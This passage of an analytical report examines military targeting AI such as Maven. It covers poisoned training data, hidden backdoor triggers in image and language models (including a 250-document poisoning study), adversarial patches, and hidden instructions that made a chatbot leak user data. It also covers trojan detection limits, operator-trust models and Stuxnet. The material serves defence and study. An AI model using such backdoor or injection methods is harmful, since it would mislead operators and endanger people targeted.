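The growth is evidence that the institution did not abandon Maven after Minab, but it is much weaker evidence of operators' trust in the system, partly because of its timing. Mazol gave the figure of 100,000 on 22 September, a day after the Los Angeles Times published the officials' account of over-reliance, so almost all the new users had joined before that account was public. News reports had raised the possibility of an AI error since March, but a soldier who believed Albergotti's sources would have blamed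 the database.

Many users may also have had little choice but to rely on Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Users who lose confidence in Maven may have no older system to go back to, and so may keep relying on it without trusting it.

The number of users can also rise while some users come to trust the system less. If 50,000 new people opened accounts, the number would double even if a few thousand experienced targeting staff began to double-check every fixed site. That double-checking would matter more for the next strike than the new accounts.

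Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August that AI had sped up intelligence work enough to make previously impossible missions possible. He also said that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). He was talking about deliberate fakes, not about Maven or the ship, but an operator could likewise use a targeting system every day while doubting some of the data that goes into it.

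The number of Maven users does not measure how many people rely on it for targeting. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August, and the Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. A Marine who opens the program only to file a situation report counts as a user even if he does not trust its target lists.

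## Poisoned data and deceived sensors: how targeting AI can be compromised

The false entry for the Minab school resulted from neglect, but an adversary could put a similar error into a targeting system on purpose. The four main ways to do this are to corrupt a model's training data, plant a hidden trigger in the model, deceive the sensor, or alter the live data that the system consults. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss most of these attacks.

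| Route | What the adversary changes | What the operator would see | Would an ordinary accuracy test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | The examples or labels the model learns from | More wrong labels than usual, perhaps for one type of vehicle | Often, if the test images are clean and include that type |
| Hidden trigger | The model, so that it errs only when a chosen pattern appears | Normal output until the pattern appears, then a wrong label or no label | No, because the test images do not contain the pattern |
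| Deceived sensor | The object or its surroundings | A decoy marked as a target, or a real target left unmarked | No, unless the testers include decoys and disguises |
| Altered live data | Records, coordinates or messages the system looks up | A normal-looking entry with a wrong place, date or status | No, because the model can work perfectly on false records |

A test can miss corrupted training data when the test images come from the same collection as the training images. Developers often set aside part of one large collection for testing. If an adversary has mislabelled fuel trucks throughout that collection, the test images carry the same false labels, and the model scores well by repeating them.

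A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, usually comes from a narrower kind of poisoning. The adversary adds examples that pair a chosen pattern, such as a marking on a roof, with a wrong answer. The model learns to give that answer only when the pattern is present. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* that a team at Johns Hopkins University planted a backdoor in a common object-detection model. An adversary may not need the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that attackers insert by changing a model's internal numbers or its design. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and ready-made models that developers now build on.

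An adversary can deceive a sensor without altering the software. A good decoy, such as a dummy missile launcher, can fool both the analyst and the classifier. A printed pattern designed to confuse a classifier would look odd to a person, who could still see the truck it covered. But an analyst who opens only the images that the software has marked would not see the truck if the pattern kept the software from marking its image.

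Altered live data may be the hardest to notice, because the picture and the model are both intact. If an enemy moved a building from the no-strike list to the target list, the record would look like any other. Nathaniel Bastian of DARPA argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people focus too much on the model, when the sensors, data pipeline and data links are also vulnerable.

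Attackers can also manipulate language models through the text they read. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers hid instructions in material that a chatbot would read. In one case, the chatbot leaked personal data from a user's files. An analyst who asked a manipulated model to summarise ten reports might get a fluent answer that left one of them out.

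### A trigger planted with 250 documents

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that an adversary had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns).

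The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

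For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an adversary had to poison 0.1% of the text, as previously assumed, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and for one that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely had any effect, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would probably have seen normal output.

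The study is weaker evidence about targeting than readers might conclude from its headline number. An operator would notice gibberish at once, so useful sabotage would need to produce a wrong answer that looked right. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers found complex behaviours harder to plant. ExecutiveGov's claim that the method works on a language model "of any size" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The researchers also did not test whether the triggers would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

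None of the models was a targeting system either. A classifier that recognises missile launchers learns from labelled images. Many of those images may come from a military's own sensors, and an outsider cannot edit such images as easily as a web page. Anthropic says attackers in general have been limited mainly by which data they can reach, not by how many examples they need.

The result still matters for targeting because of Claude's role in Maven. Military and industry sources told CBS News that operators use Claude to ask questions about battlefield data in plain English (*AI warfare is here*, 2026). Like other commercial language models, Claude learns partly from public web pages.

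### Hiding from the camera

Sensor deception has been tested more outdoors, with less alarming results. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Many of these attacks require too much knowledge of the system or are impractical to carry out.

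On a computer, the attacks cut a simple image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the researchers used full knowledge of the model, and to 18% when they used none. Digital patterns known as adversarial patches also reduced detection to nearly zero in all three models they tried. The researchers then attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. These disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A patch might have to be as large as a football field to work from much farther away.

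Zhang and colleagues also calculated that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, the software would still identify a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This calculation treats each frame as independent. But successive frames look much alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between identifications could be much longer.

Simple tricks sometimes did more damage than sophisticated ones. Software that identified speakers from recordings was right 82% of the time. A well-known attack designed to fool speech software cut its accuracy to 70%. Lowering the recordings' sampling rate by 10% cut it to 32%, and listeners could not hear the difference.

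Later outdoor tests with patches have given mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put patches about 1.2 metres long on the roofs of ordinary cars. They filmed the cars from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres, both above the height at which the patches on the Jeep had failed. From the building, the patches cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by 66% to 80%. The drone results varied more, from a 79% cut in shade to 25% in one sunlit test.

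This result does challenge RAND's height limit, but the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. A detector can also still detect a vehicle with lower confidence. In the computer tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the designed one, so some of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) detected no effect from printed decals. However, their test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so it could not exclude the 12.1% their simulation had predicted.

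Some other physical tests used model cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports complete success with a 3D-printed car placed against projected images. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests with patterns printed on 1:24 scale cars. These tests show that a pattern can survive printing, but they leave out most of what made the patches on the Jeep fail.

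None of these teams tested a military targeting system. Their results do not weaken RAND's conclusion for aircraft at high altitude, but they make it less certain for small drones flying at a few tens of metres.

RAND's conclusion is also limited because Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for future work. They noted that a flood of false targets could waste so much time that analysts would have to ignore the AI. An adversary might aim for that, since it would deprive the other side of the system without tampering with its code.

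They set aside digital tampering because the adversary would first have to break into the network, and could then launch more destructive attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) similarly treats strong cyber defence as the first line of protection against most attacks on AI. But a dishonest insider would not need to break in. Hidden changes may also be more useful to an enemy than destruction, because the victim keeps relying on the system.

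### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Because triggers stay dormant in normal testing, investigators need other ways to find them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop some. The teams settled on two methods:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running it. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when investigators have similar models for comparison.
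- Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off the bad behaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it takes far more computing.

Detectors that did well in one set of tests often did less well in others. Methods for images needed a lot of rework to handle text, and many detectors adapted too closely to the models they were trained on.

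The four best detectors in one round separated poisoned language models from clean ones without error, but their results varied widely when the testers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. In the worst case, the results were close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a similar test on question-answering models, most detectors did only slightly worse.

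A less reliable trigger could still be useful to an enemy. Hiding a launcher throughout a long video requires a trigger that works almost every time, but a few well-timed errors might be enough to make operators doubt the whole system.

Searches for planted triggers can also raise false alarms. A clean model can learn accidental shortcuts from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an enemy can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call them "natural" trojans. An investigator who finds a pattern that makes the model miss tanks may be unable to tell whether the cause is sabotage or poor training. The model needs fixing either way, but only sabotage gives a reason to suspect the supplier and everything else it delivered.

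Backdoors are even harder to find in language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. TrojAI also did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well detection would work on the largest models in use.

### Why a repair may not settle the matter

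Zhang and colleagues wrote that once someone has detected an attack, it is often trivial to update a model against that specific example. In one simulation, they placed radar reflectors on vehicles, which cut a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on examples that included the reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Reese and colleagues concluded that defenders can reduce the threat from hidden triggers but cannot be certain that a model is completely clean.

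Both can be right. The RAND team knew exactly what the reflectors looked like, so it could test the repair against them. Investigators who suspect a trigger may know only that something went wrong, or may have found only one of several triggers in the model.

More training on clean data can weaken a trigger without removing it. Souly and colleagues kept training three versions of a model with the English-to-German trigger after the poisoning had stopped. In all three, the trigger worked almost every time at first, then faded at different rates. It initially faded faster in one version than in another, but later worked more often in that version. A single good test result partway through would therefore have been a poor guide to how much of the trigger remained.

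A new model built from scratch will learn from the same poisoned data unless someone has found it. For the largest models in the study, that would have meant finding 250 documents among some 260 billion tokens, or word fragments.

A good accuracy score after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the model would probably have passed the same test before being repaired. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a repaired model still contains a trigger. If models with and without triggers pass the accuracy test equally often, a pass leaves that chance at 20%.

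A detector that catches 80% of triggered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would be more useful. If it does not flag a model, the chance that the model has a trigger falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 5%. But if the detector is no better than guessing for this type of trigger, the chance stays at 20%. An operator who hears only that the model "passed its checks" cannot tell which figure applies.

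### Evidence from fielded systems

DARPA started its SABER programme to find out how such attacks would work on a battlefield. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI systems under realistic conditions. Most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Bastian, who manages the programme, said there was no well-developed way to assess systems already in use.

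That was SABER's starting point rather than one of its results, and no findings from its exercises appear to be public yet. The American software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had won a two-year contract to develop physical attacks for the programme and take part in field tests, so the work may continue into 2028.

The findings will also apply only indirectly to targeting. The test systems are a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone, each with more than one type of sensor, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). If the red team makes the vehicle misread the ground ahead, that will show that an attack can work outside a laboratory, but not whether an analyst would notice a false label in Maven.

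According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". By that account, no enemy is publicly confirmed to have compromised a targeting AI in service. This is only mildly reassuring, because DARPA also says the ability to check deployed military systems for such weaknesses is limited. A successful trigger might look like an ordinary missed target, and an armed force that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

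## When suspicion of tampering should end reliance: the US Air Force warning of 2021

At a conference in 2021, Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber, warned that the service had to defend its AI as well as acquire it. If an adversary could "inject uncertainty into any part of that process", she said, "we're kind of dead in the water". The prediction that confidence "would evaporate in an instant" comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's report of the conference and is in the magazine's words, not O'Brien's.

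The magazine described what would happen if hackers corrupted the data, while O'Brien spoke of uncertainty, which an adversary might create without altering anything.

The article gives no example of a military unit losing confidence in this way, though it cites a national commission's finding that attacks were already affecting commercial AI. Ed Vasko, a cybersecurity director at Boise State University, said the new systems effectively require airmen to give up their own judgement and trust the algorithm's, which is one reason to expect serious harm. If so, the extent of that harm would depend largely on how well airmen could work without the algorithm.

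### When ignoring the aid becomes the better choice

Suppose an operator working alone identifies 75% of vehicles correctly, a clean aid 92%, and a compromised aid 20%. The operator must either follow the aid on every vehicle or ignore it.

Let *h* be the operator's unaided accuracy, *r* the aid's accuracy when clean, *q* its accuracy when compromised, and *c* the probability that it is compromised. An operator who follows the aid will be right, on average, (1 − *c*)*r* + *cq* of the time. That is better than *h* only while

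*c* < (*r* − *h*) / (*r* − *q*)

With these figures the limit is 0.17 / 0.72, or about 24%. An operator who puts the probability of compromise at 30% should therefore stop following the aid, even though it is probably clean. The limit changes a good deal with the operator's skill and the severity of the tampering (*r* is 0.92 throughout):

| Operator's unaided accuracy | Limit if a compromised aid is always wrong | Limit if it is right 20% of the time | Limit if it is right 50% of the time |
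|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 44% | 76% |
| 75% | 18% | 24% | 40% |
| 85% | 8% | 10% | 17% |

Skilled operators should be the first to stop using the aid because they lose the least by working alone. Operators who have let their own skills fade, as Patriot officers had by 2003, may do better to keep following a machine they seriously doubt.

The last column shows roughly the effect of random interference on an aid that chooses between two answers, such as friend or enemy. To push its accuracy down to 20%, someone has to steer it towards wrong answers.

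An adversary who chooses which errors the aid makes can also do great damage while barely changing its average accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers, and tampering makes the aid miss all 20 while it works normally on the rest. Its overall accuracy falls only from 92% to about 90%. An operator who put that 90% into the formula would conclude that the aid was worth following even if it was certainly compromised. For the launchers alone, its accuracy is zero and the limit is 18%. The operator therefore needs to decide how far to trust the aid on the targets an enemy would most want to hide, a distinction that Lee and See call functional specificity.

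### How a small doubt becomes a large one

An operator's estimate of *c* should change with the evidence. Suppose the estimate starts at 1%. Suppose also that a compromised system produces an anomaly every day, such as a label that plainly contradicts the picture, and that a clean system produces one on 5% of days.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 such systems are compromised. On the first day, all 100 produce an anomaly, but so do 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. An operator who sees an anomaly should therefore put the probability of compromise at 100 in 595, or about 17%. On the second day, all 100 compromised systems produce another anomaly, but only about 25 of those 495 clean systems do. After two anomalies, the probability is about 100 in 125, or 80%.

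After the first anomaly, the probability of tampering is 17%, and following the aid still gives an expected accuracy of 80%, better than the operator's own 75%. After the second, the probability of tampering is 80%, and following the aid gives an expected accuracy of only 34%. A sensible operator would therefore follow every label after the first anomaly and none after the second. A commander might mistake this for panic, although the operator's belief changed no faster than the evidence justified.

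The jump depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Probability of compromise after one anomaly | After two |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 17% | 80% |
| Clean systems produce anomalies on only 1% of days | 50% | 99% |
| Clean systems produce them on 20% of days | 5% | 20% |
| A compromised system produces them on only 20% of days | 4% | 14% |
| The anomalies share a cause, so a clean system that has had one has an 80% chance of another | 17% | 20% |

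In the second and third rows, one anomaly is enough to justify abandoning a very dependable system, at least until someone has investigated it, while a system that often malfunctions can produce two anomalies and still be worth following. An adversary would therefore find it easier to hide tampering in the less dependable system.

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, identifies the same difficulty between states. It finds that governments may struggle to tell an ordinary malfunction of a fragile model from a deliberate attack, or to establish who was responsible, and that this ambiguity can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. The study analysed five hypothetical scenarios, not the actual behaviour of governments.

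The fourth row is closer to what a careful enemy would do. The first example assumes that a compromised system produces anomalies every day, so a single day without any would prove the system was not compromised. No operator should assume this about a real system. If tampering causes anomalies only occasionally, then on these figures two anomalies should not end reliance on the system.

The last row shows the risk of counting the same problem twice. Fog or a damaged sensor may produce several strange labels one after another, in which case the second label adds little evidence beyond the first.

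The starting figure of 1% is also an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found many attacks impractical, which supports a lower figure, at least for attempts to hide objects from a camera. If the starting figure were 0.1%, two anomalies would raise the probability to about 29%, just above the limit. If it were 5%, perhaps because intelligence had warned of an intrusion, a single anomaly would raise the probability to 51%.

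### Costly errors and independent checks

So far every error has counted the same. But an enemy who can choose the aid's errors may choose expensive ones, such as labelling a clinic as a command post. If each error by a compromised aid costs *k* times as much as any other error, the limit becomes

*c* < (*r* − *h*) / (*k*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *r*))

If *k* is 5, the limit falls from 24% to about 4%, and the first anomaly is enough to end reliance.

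A crew's own errors can also do more harm than the aid's. An air-defence crew working without its aid, for example, may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. If the crew's errors do twice as much harm as the aid's, the original limit rises from 24% to 58%. Two crews with the same software and the same evidence of tampering could therefore be right to make opposite choices, depending on which errors would do more harm in their situation.

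Most operators can also ask someone else to check the target. Suppose an analyst who has not seen the aid's label is right 90% of the time, but the delay does as much harm as losing five percentage points of accuracy. Checking is then as good as being right 85% of the time with no delay. Following the aid is better than checking only while the probability of compromise is below about 10%, and checking is always better than working alone, which is right 75% of the time. The operator should start asking for checks after the first anomaly and keep doing so after the second, so the sudden switch to working alone never happens.

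This works only if there are enough analysts. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces were already short of people to check targets. If a unit can check only one target in ten, the operator still has to follow or ignore the aid on the other nine, and the 24% limit still applies to those.

### Why a good record may reassure too much

A long run of correct labels is normally evidence that a system is sound, but an adversary who plans ahead can make that evidence much weaker.

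Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Reliability can be communicated only through actions, so people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, but an enemy can do this too. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) summarises the result by saying that a hostile adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Such an adviser may be accurate for years and then lie when a single decision is worth more than the reputation.

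In a numerical example from *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987), a board has to fill a post five times in a row. Each time, it can choose a safe candidate or a more effective one who may secretly prefer a harmful policy. The board initially sees a one-in-three chance that the effective candidate is well-meaning. In the paper's solution, a candidate with bad intentions behaves well for the first three rounds, has a 50% chance of misbehaving in the fourth and always misbehaves in the fifth.

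Good and bad candidates act identically for three rounds, so the board's estimate should stay at one in three. A fourth good round raises it only to one in two. If a bad candidate had instead misbehaved at random half the time from the beginning, four good rounds would have raised the estimate to 89%. The same record is much weaker evidence when the candidate knows that the board is watching.

Months of correct labels from a targeting model are good evidence against random faults, but almost no evidence against a hidden trigger, which an enemy could leave unused until the first night of a war.

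The comparison has limits. A targeting aid has no motives of its own, so the theory applies only if an enemy controls when it fails. The theory does not cover poisoned data that degrade a model's labels from the start. An enemy may also be unable to wait, because the next software update could remove the trigger before the enemy uses it. Economists have studied such deception mostly between people, though *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies some of their ideas about reputation to people who delegate tasks to AI.

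These models give the magazine's prediction some theoretical support. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), whose own model concerns a spy who hides what he knows, write that trust is typically built early and then exploited, which destroys it. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, one bad act proves bad intent because a well-meaning candidate never commits one.

Even an uncompromised classifier makes mistakes. Morris mentions a later version of Sobel's model, by the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in which advisers receive imperfect information, which is closer to an operator's situation. A lie can then pass for an honest error, so a single wrong label need not end trust, and the enemy may be able to deceive the operator more than once.

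### Attacks that drive users away

An enemy who wants to keep misleading operators has to avoid alarming them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that visible attacks are self-limiting because people stop relying on the AI after a few conspicuous errors, and the attacker can then no longer influence their decisions.

A simulation tested the idea over ten successive tasks, in which the AI was right 80% of the time and the person 90%. After a small number of attacks, further ones did no more harm because the simulated person had begun to override the AI.

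The study simulated the person, who lost trust because the researchers had written a rule that made this happen. The result shows what follows if people react this way, not whether they do. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that real reliance varies much more with the person and the task. Real data are scarce, and their search of 9,275 listed papers on attacks of this kind found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people using the systems.

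Their main simulation also differs from the case that matters most in targeting, where the AI is more accurate than the operator. In the simulation, the person was more accurate than the AI, so by the formula above they should never have followed it, and they lost nothing by stopping. An operator who is right 75% of the time and gives up an aid that is right 92% of the time loses 17 percentage points of accuracy. A visible attack may therefore end the enemy's influence over the labels but still deprive the operator of a useful aid.

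Time pressure may also weaken the self-limiting effect. Fan and colleagues note that people making urgent decisions may skip their checks and rely entirely on the AI, even when the stakes are high. Without those checks, they would miss the errors that would have made them rely on it less.

### Could a false rumour do the same harm?

If an enemy only wants operators to stop using a system, claiming to have compromised it may be easier than doing so. O'Brien's warning about uncertainty would cover such a claim, although she was mainly discussing how to defend algorithms and training data.

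In principle, a rumour of tampering should often have little effect, because an enemy can spread it whether or not it is true. An enemy with a working trigger also has good reason to keep quiet about it. If operators know the enemy started the rumour, they might reasonably leave their estimate unchanged.

Operators may not know where a rumour of tampering came from. Suppose such a rumour is five times as likely to circulate when an aid is compromised, because insiders sometimes leak the truth. Hearing it should then raise the probability of compromise from 1% to about 5%. That is far below the 24% limit, so operators should keep using the aid. But it is just above the 4% limit that applies when a compromised aid's errors do five times as much harm, so even a weak rumour could justify setting the aid aside in those cases.

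A false rumour does less damage per decision than successful tampering. Operators who believe the rumour can lose the 17 points they gained from the aid, whereas those who follow a compromised aid lose 72 points compared with a clean one. But a rumour may reach every unit with the software. If operators ignore a clean aid for 1,000 decisions, they can expect about 170 more errors, while a trigger that spoils 20 decisions adds about 18. Those 18 errors may be much worse because the enemy has chosen them, but a rumour takes almost no resources to start and leaves no altered code for investigators to find.

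The effect could spread to allies. RAND concludes that the "(perceived)" vulnerability of AI systems to attack undermines the credibility of UK defence with both allies and adversaries. The word "perceived" implies that the weakness need not be real to do this damage. An ally that receives a list of targets usually can't see how the software has been behaving, so it has less evidence of normal operation than the operators do to weigh against a rumour. An official denial may not help much, since a government would probably issue one whether or not the rumour was true.

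## Two attacks that undermined confidence in equipment: Stuxnet and GPS jamming in Ukraine

Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Russian jamming disrupted satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine. Neither attack involved AI targeting, but in both an enemy interfered with equipment that people relied on, and there is some record of what those people did next. That record consists mostly of inspectors' counts and stories from the attacking side for Iran, and of hit rates and only a few accounts from gun crews for Ukraine.

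### Normal readings from a failing plant

At Natanz, Iran enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin gas at very high speed. In 2008 some of them began to fail, and the staff could not explain why. Citing mainly anonymous officials, Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the United States and Israel had built a worm to sabotage the centrifuges. The worm took over the computers that controlled the machines and ran them in ways that broke them. It first recorded normal operation for weeks, then sent normal signals to the control room during an attack.

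The plant's poor record helped hide the sabotage. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner's (2013) technical analysis of the worm, Iran never got this model of centrifuge to run reliably. It built a protection system that isolated failing machines while the rest kept working. Isolated machines appeared as grey dots on the monitoring screens, and staff were so used to the dots that even official press photographs from 2008 show them.

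Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) that normal centrifuge breakage could reach 10% a year (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*). With 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak in November 2009, that would mean about 435 failures in six months. Warrick reported in the Washington Post in early 2011 that Iran had removed 900 to 1,000 over roughly the same length of time (*Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*). Twice the usual number of failures should worry an engineer, but it does not point to sabotage when bad parts or careless assembly could have the same effect.

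The attackers wanted Iran to misread the cause of the failures. One of them told Sanger they expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence", and another official said they later learned that Iran had fired people. If that is right, managers lost confidence in their own staff first, while still trusting the screens that misled everyone. In *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) treat such doubt about a state's own abilities as a distinct effect of hidden sabotage.

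### Did the staff stop trusting their instruments?

Sanger wrote that rumors later spread within the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, that the Iranians had come to distrust their instruments and had posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

This is the closest thing in the public record to operators abandoning a compromised display, but the evidence is thin. Sanger gives no date or number of people and cites no witness from the plant. The IAEA's inspectors visited Natanz regularly and could well have seen or heard about such observers, but Sanger reports only that the story was circulating.

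Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, writes that the false data convinced the plant's managers that human error had caused the damage. Vićić and colleagues describe the firings and shutdowns. Both of these later accounts rely on Sanger for these events, so they do not independently confirm them. Aanonsen also warns that the sources on the operation are opaque and selective.

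Some specialists think Sanger's sources misled him on another point. He reported that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz and spread over the internet. Schneier's *Another Stuxnet Post* relays Larry Constantine's objection that the worm had no means of spreading that way. Langner also doubted the escape story and suspected that one of the sources was shifting blame, but he found the psychological side of Sanger's account convincing. He wrote that many of the worm's effects would have looked like operator error, and that the plant might eventually have struggled to recruit people for such a risky job. Experts could test the escape story against the worm's code, but they have no similar way to test the story of the radios.

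The dates do not fit well either. Sanger's sources said the worm disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, shortly after it became public. Albright and colleagues used IAEA reports to place the loss of about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. These may have been separate events, since Sanger describes the summer loss as temporary. But if the officials misdated their operation's main success, their second-hand knowledge of the control room deserves even more caution.

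If the story is true, the staff acted sensibly, because their displays were false and the worm could not alter what a person in the hall saw or heard. They still needed some instruments, because an observer might hear a centrifuge break but could not see the gas pressure inside it.

When a few centrifuges failed, according to Sanger, the Iranians would shut down the whole group of 164 and search every machine for sabotage. IAEA cameras also showed workers carting away centrifuges that had seemed to be running well. "They overreacted," one official said, but this may have been a reasonable precaution for engineers who, unlike the official, didn't know exactly what the worm did. The machines in a group shared pipes and controls, so a fault in one could be a sign of trouble in the rest. The Iranians were also right that someone was sabotaging them. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into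 their supplies for years.

These searches also cast doubt on the claim that Iran blamed only its own incompetence. The Iranians took apart 164 centrifuges to look for sabotage, so they already suspected an enemy. They seem to have searched the centrifuges when the sabotage was in the control system.

### How much damage and delay followed

Albright and colleagues used IAEA reports to follow one section of the plant, which held 18 groups of centrifuges. In June 2009, 12 of the groups were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. Six were still out of operation in August 2010.

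Yet the plant as a whole began producing enriched uranium significantly faster between November 2009 and February 2010, and it held that rate for many months. The rate was well below what the machines should have achieved, and Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of product. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the breakage, partly because they could not confirm that the plant used the type of equipment the worm searched for.

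Steady output shows that Iran kept relying on the plant, but it is weaker evidence that Iran still had confidence in it, because the managers had another reason to keep production up. A European diplomat told Warrick they were determined that the IAEA's reports "would not show any drop in production". In the same article, Albright said of the worm, "If nothing else, it hit their confidence." That is a plausible guess from an outside expert who had studied the plant for years, but he was not reporting what Iranian engineers had said.

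Estimates of the delay vary widely. Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, but experts inside and outside the government told Sanger they were sceptical. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in 2013 that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment (quoted by the Cato Institute). He argued in *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), an exchange of letters, that the worm could work only while nobody noticed it, so its designers had to settle for making the plant less efficient. Barzashka (2013) went further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, suggesting that the 2009 version may have benefited Iran on balance.

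Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, which strongly supports the sceptics. The stock might have grown faster without the worm, so a delay is still possible. But the increase is hard to reconcile with Iran losing faith in the plant for long.

Iran came closest to a complete stop in mid-November 2010, months after security researchers had discovered the worm, when it briefly halted all enrichment at the plant without giving a reason. Albright and colleagues thought Iran might have been dealing with damage or cleaning the worm out of its computers. If it was cleaning them, Iran stopped relying on the whole plant once it knew about the compromise, and resumed soon afterwards. President Ahmadinejad said that Iranian experts had quickly contained the worm, but IAEA inspectors could not confirm that it was gone.

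Learning of the sabotage may even have restored some confidence. Vićić and colleagues built a mathematical model of a state deciding whether to give up a failing project. While the state does not suspect sabotage, each failure counts against its own engineers. Once it expects sabotage, it can blame some failures on the enemy, so they discourage it less. The model shows how this could happen, but it is not evidence of how Iranian leaders reasoned. The same reasoning could be dangerous in a targeting unit, where staff who had discovered one real attack might blame a poor classifier's ordinary mistakes on further enemy interference.

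### Excalibur's falling hit rate

In Ukraine, users could see their equipment failing. Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. GPS signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Jamming compromises the shell's inputs but leaves its software untouched.

The shells worked well at first but got worse as Russian forces adapted, according to a New York Times report, carried by The Japan Times (2024), on two confidential Ukrainian studies. Kyiv Post, drawing on the same reporting, says researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 shells that howitzers fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. A Washington Post account of the same Ukrainian research, carried by Sun Journal, says it fell from more than 50% to below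 10%.

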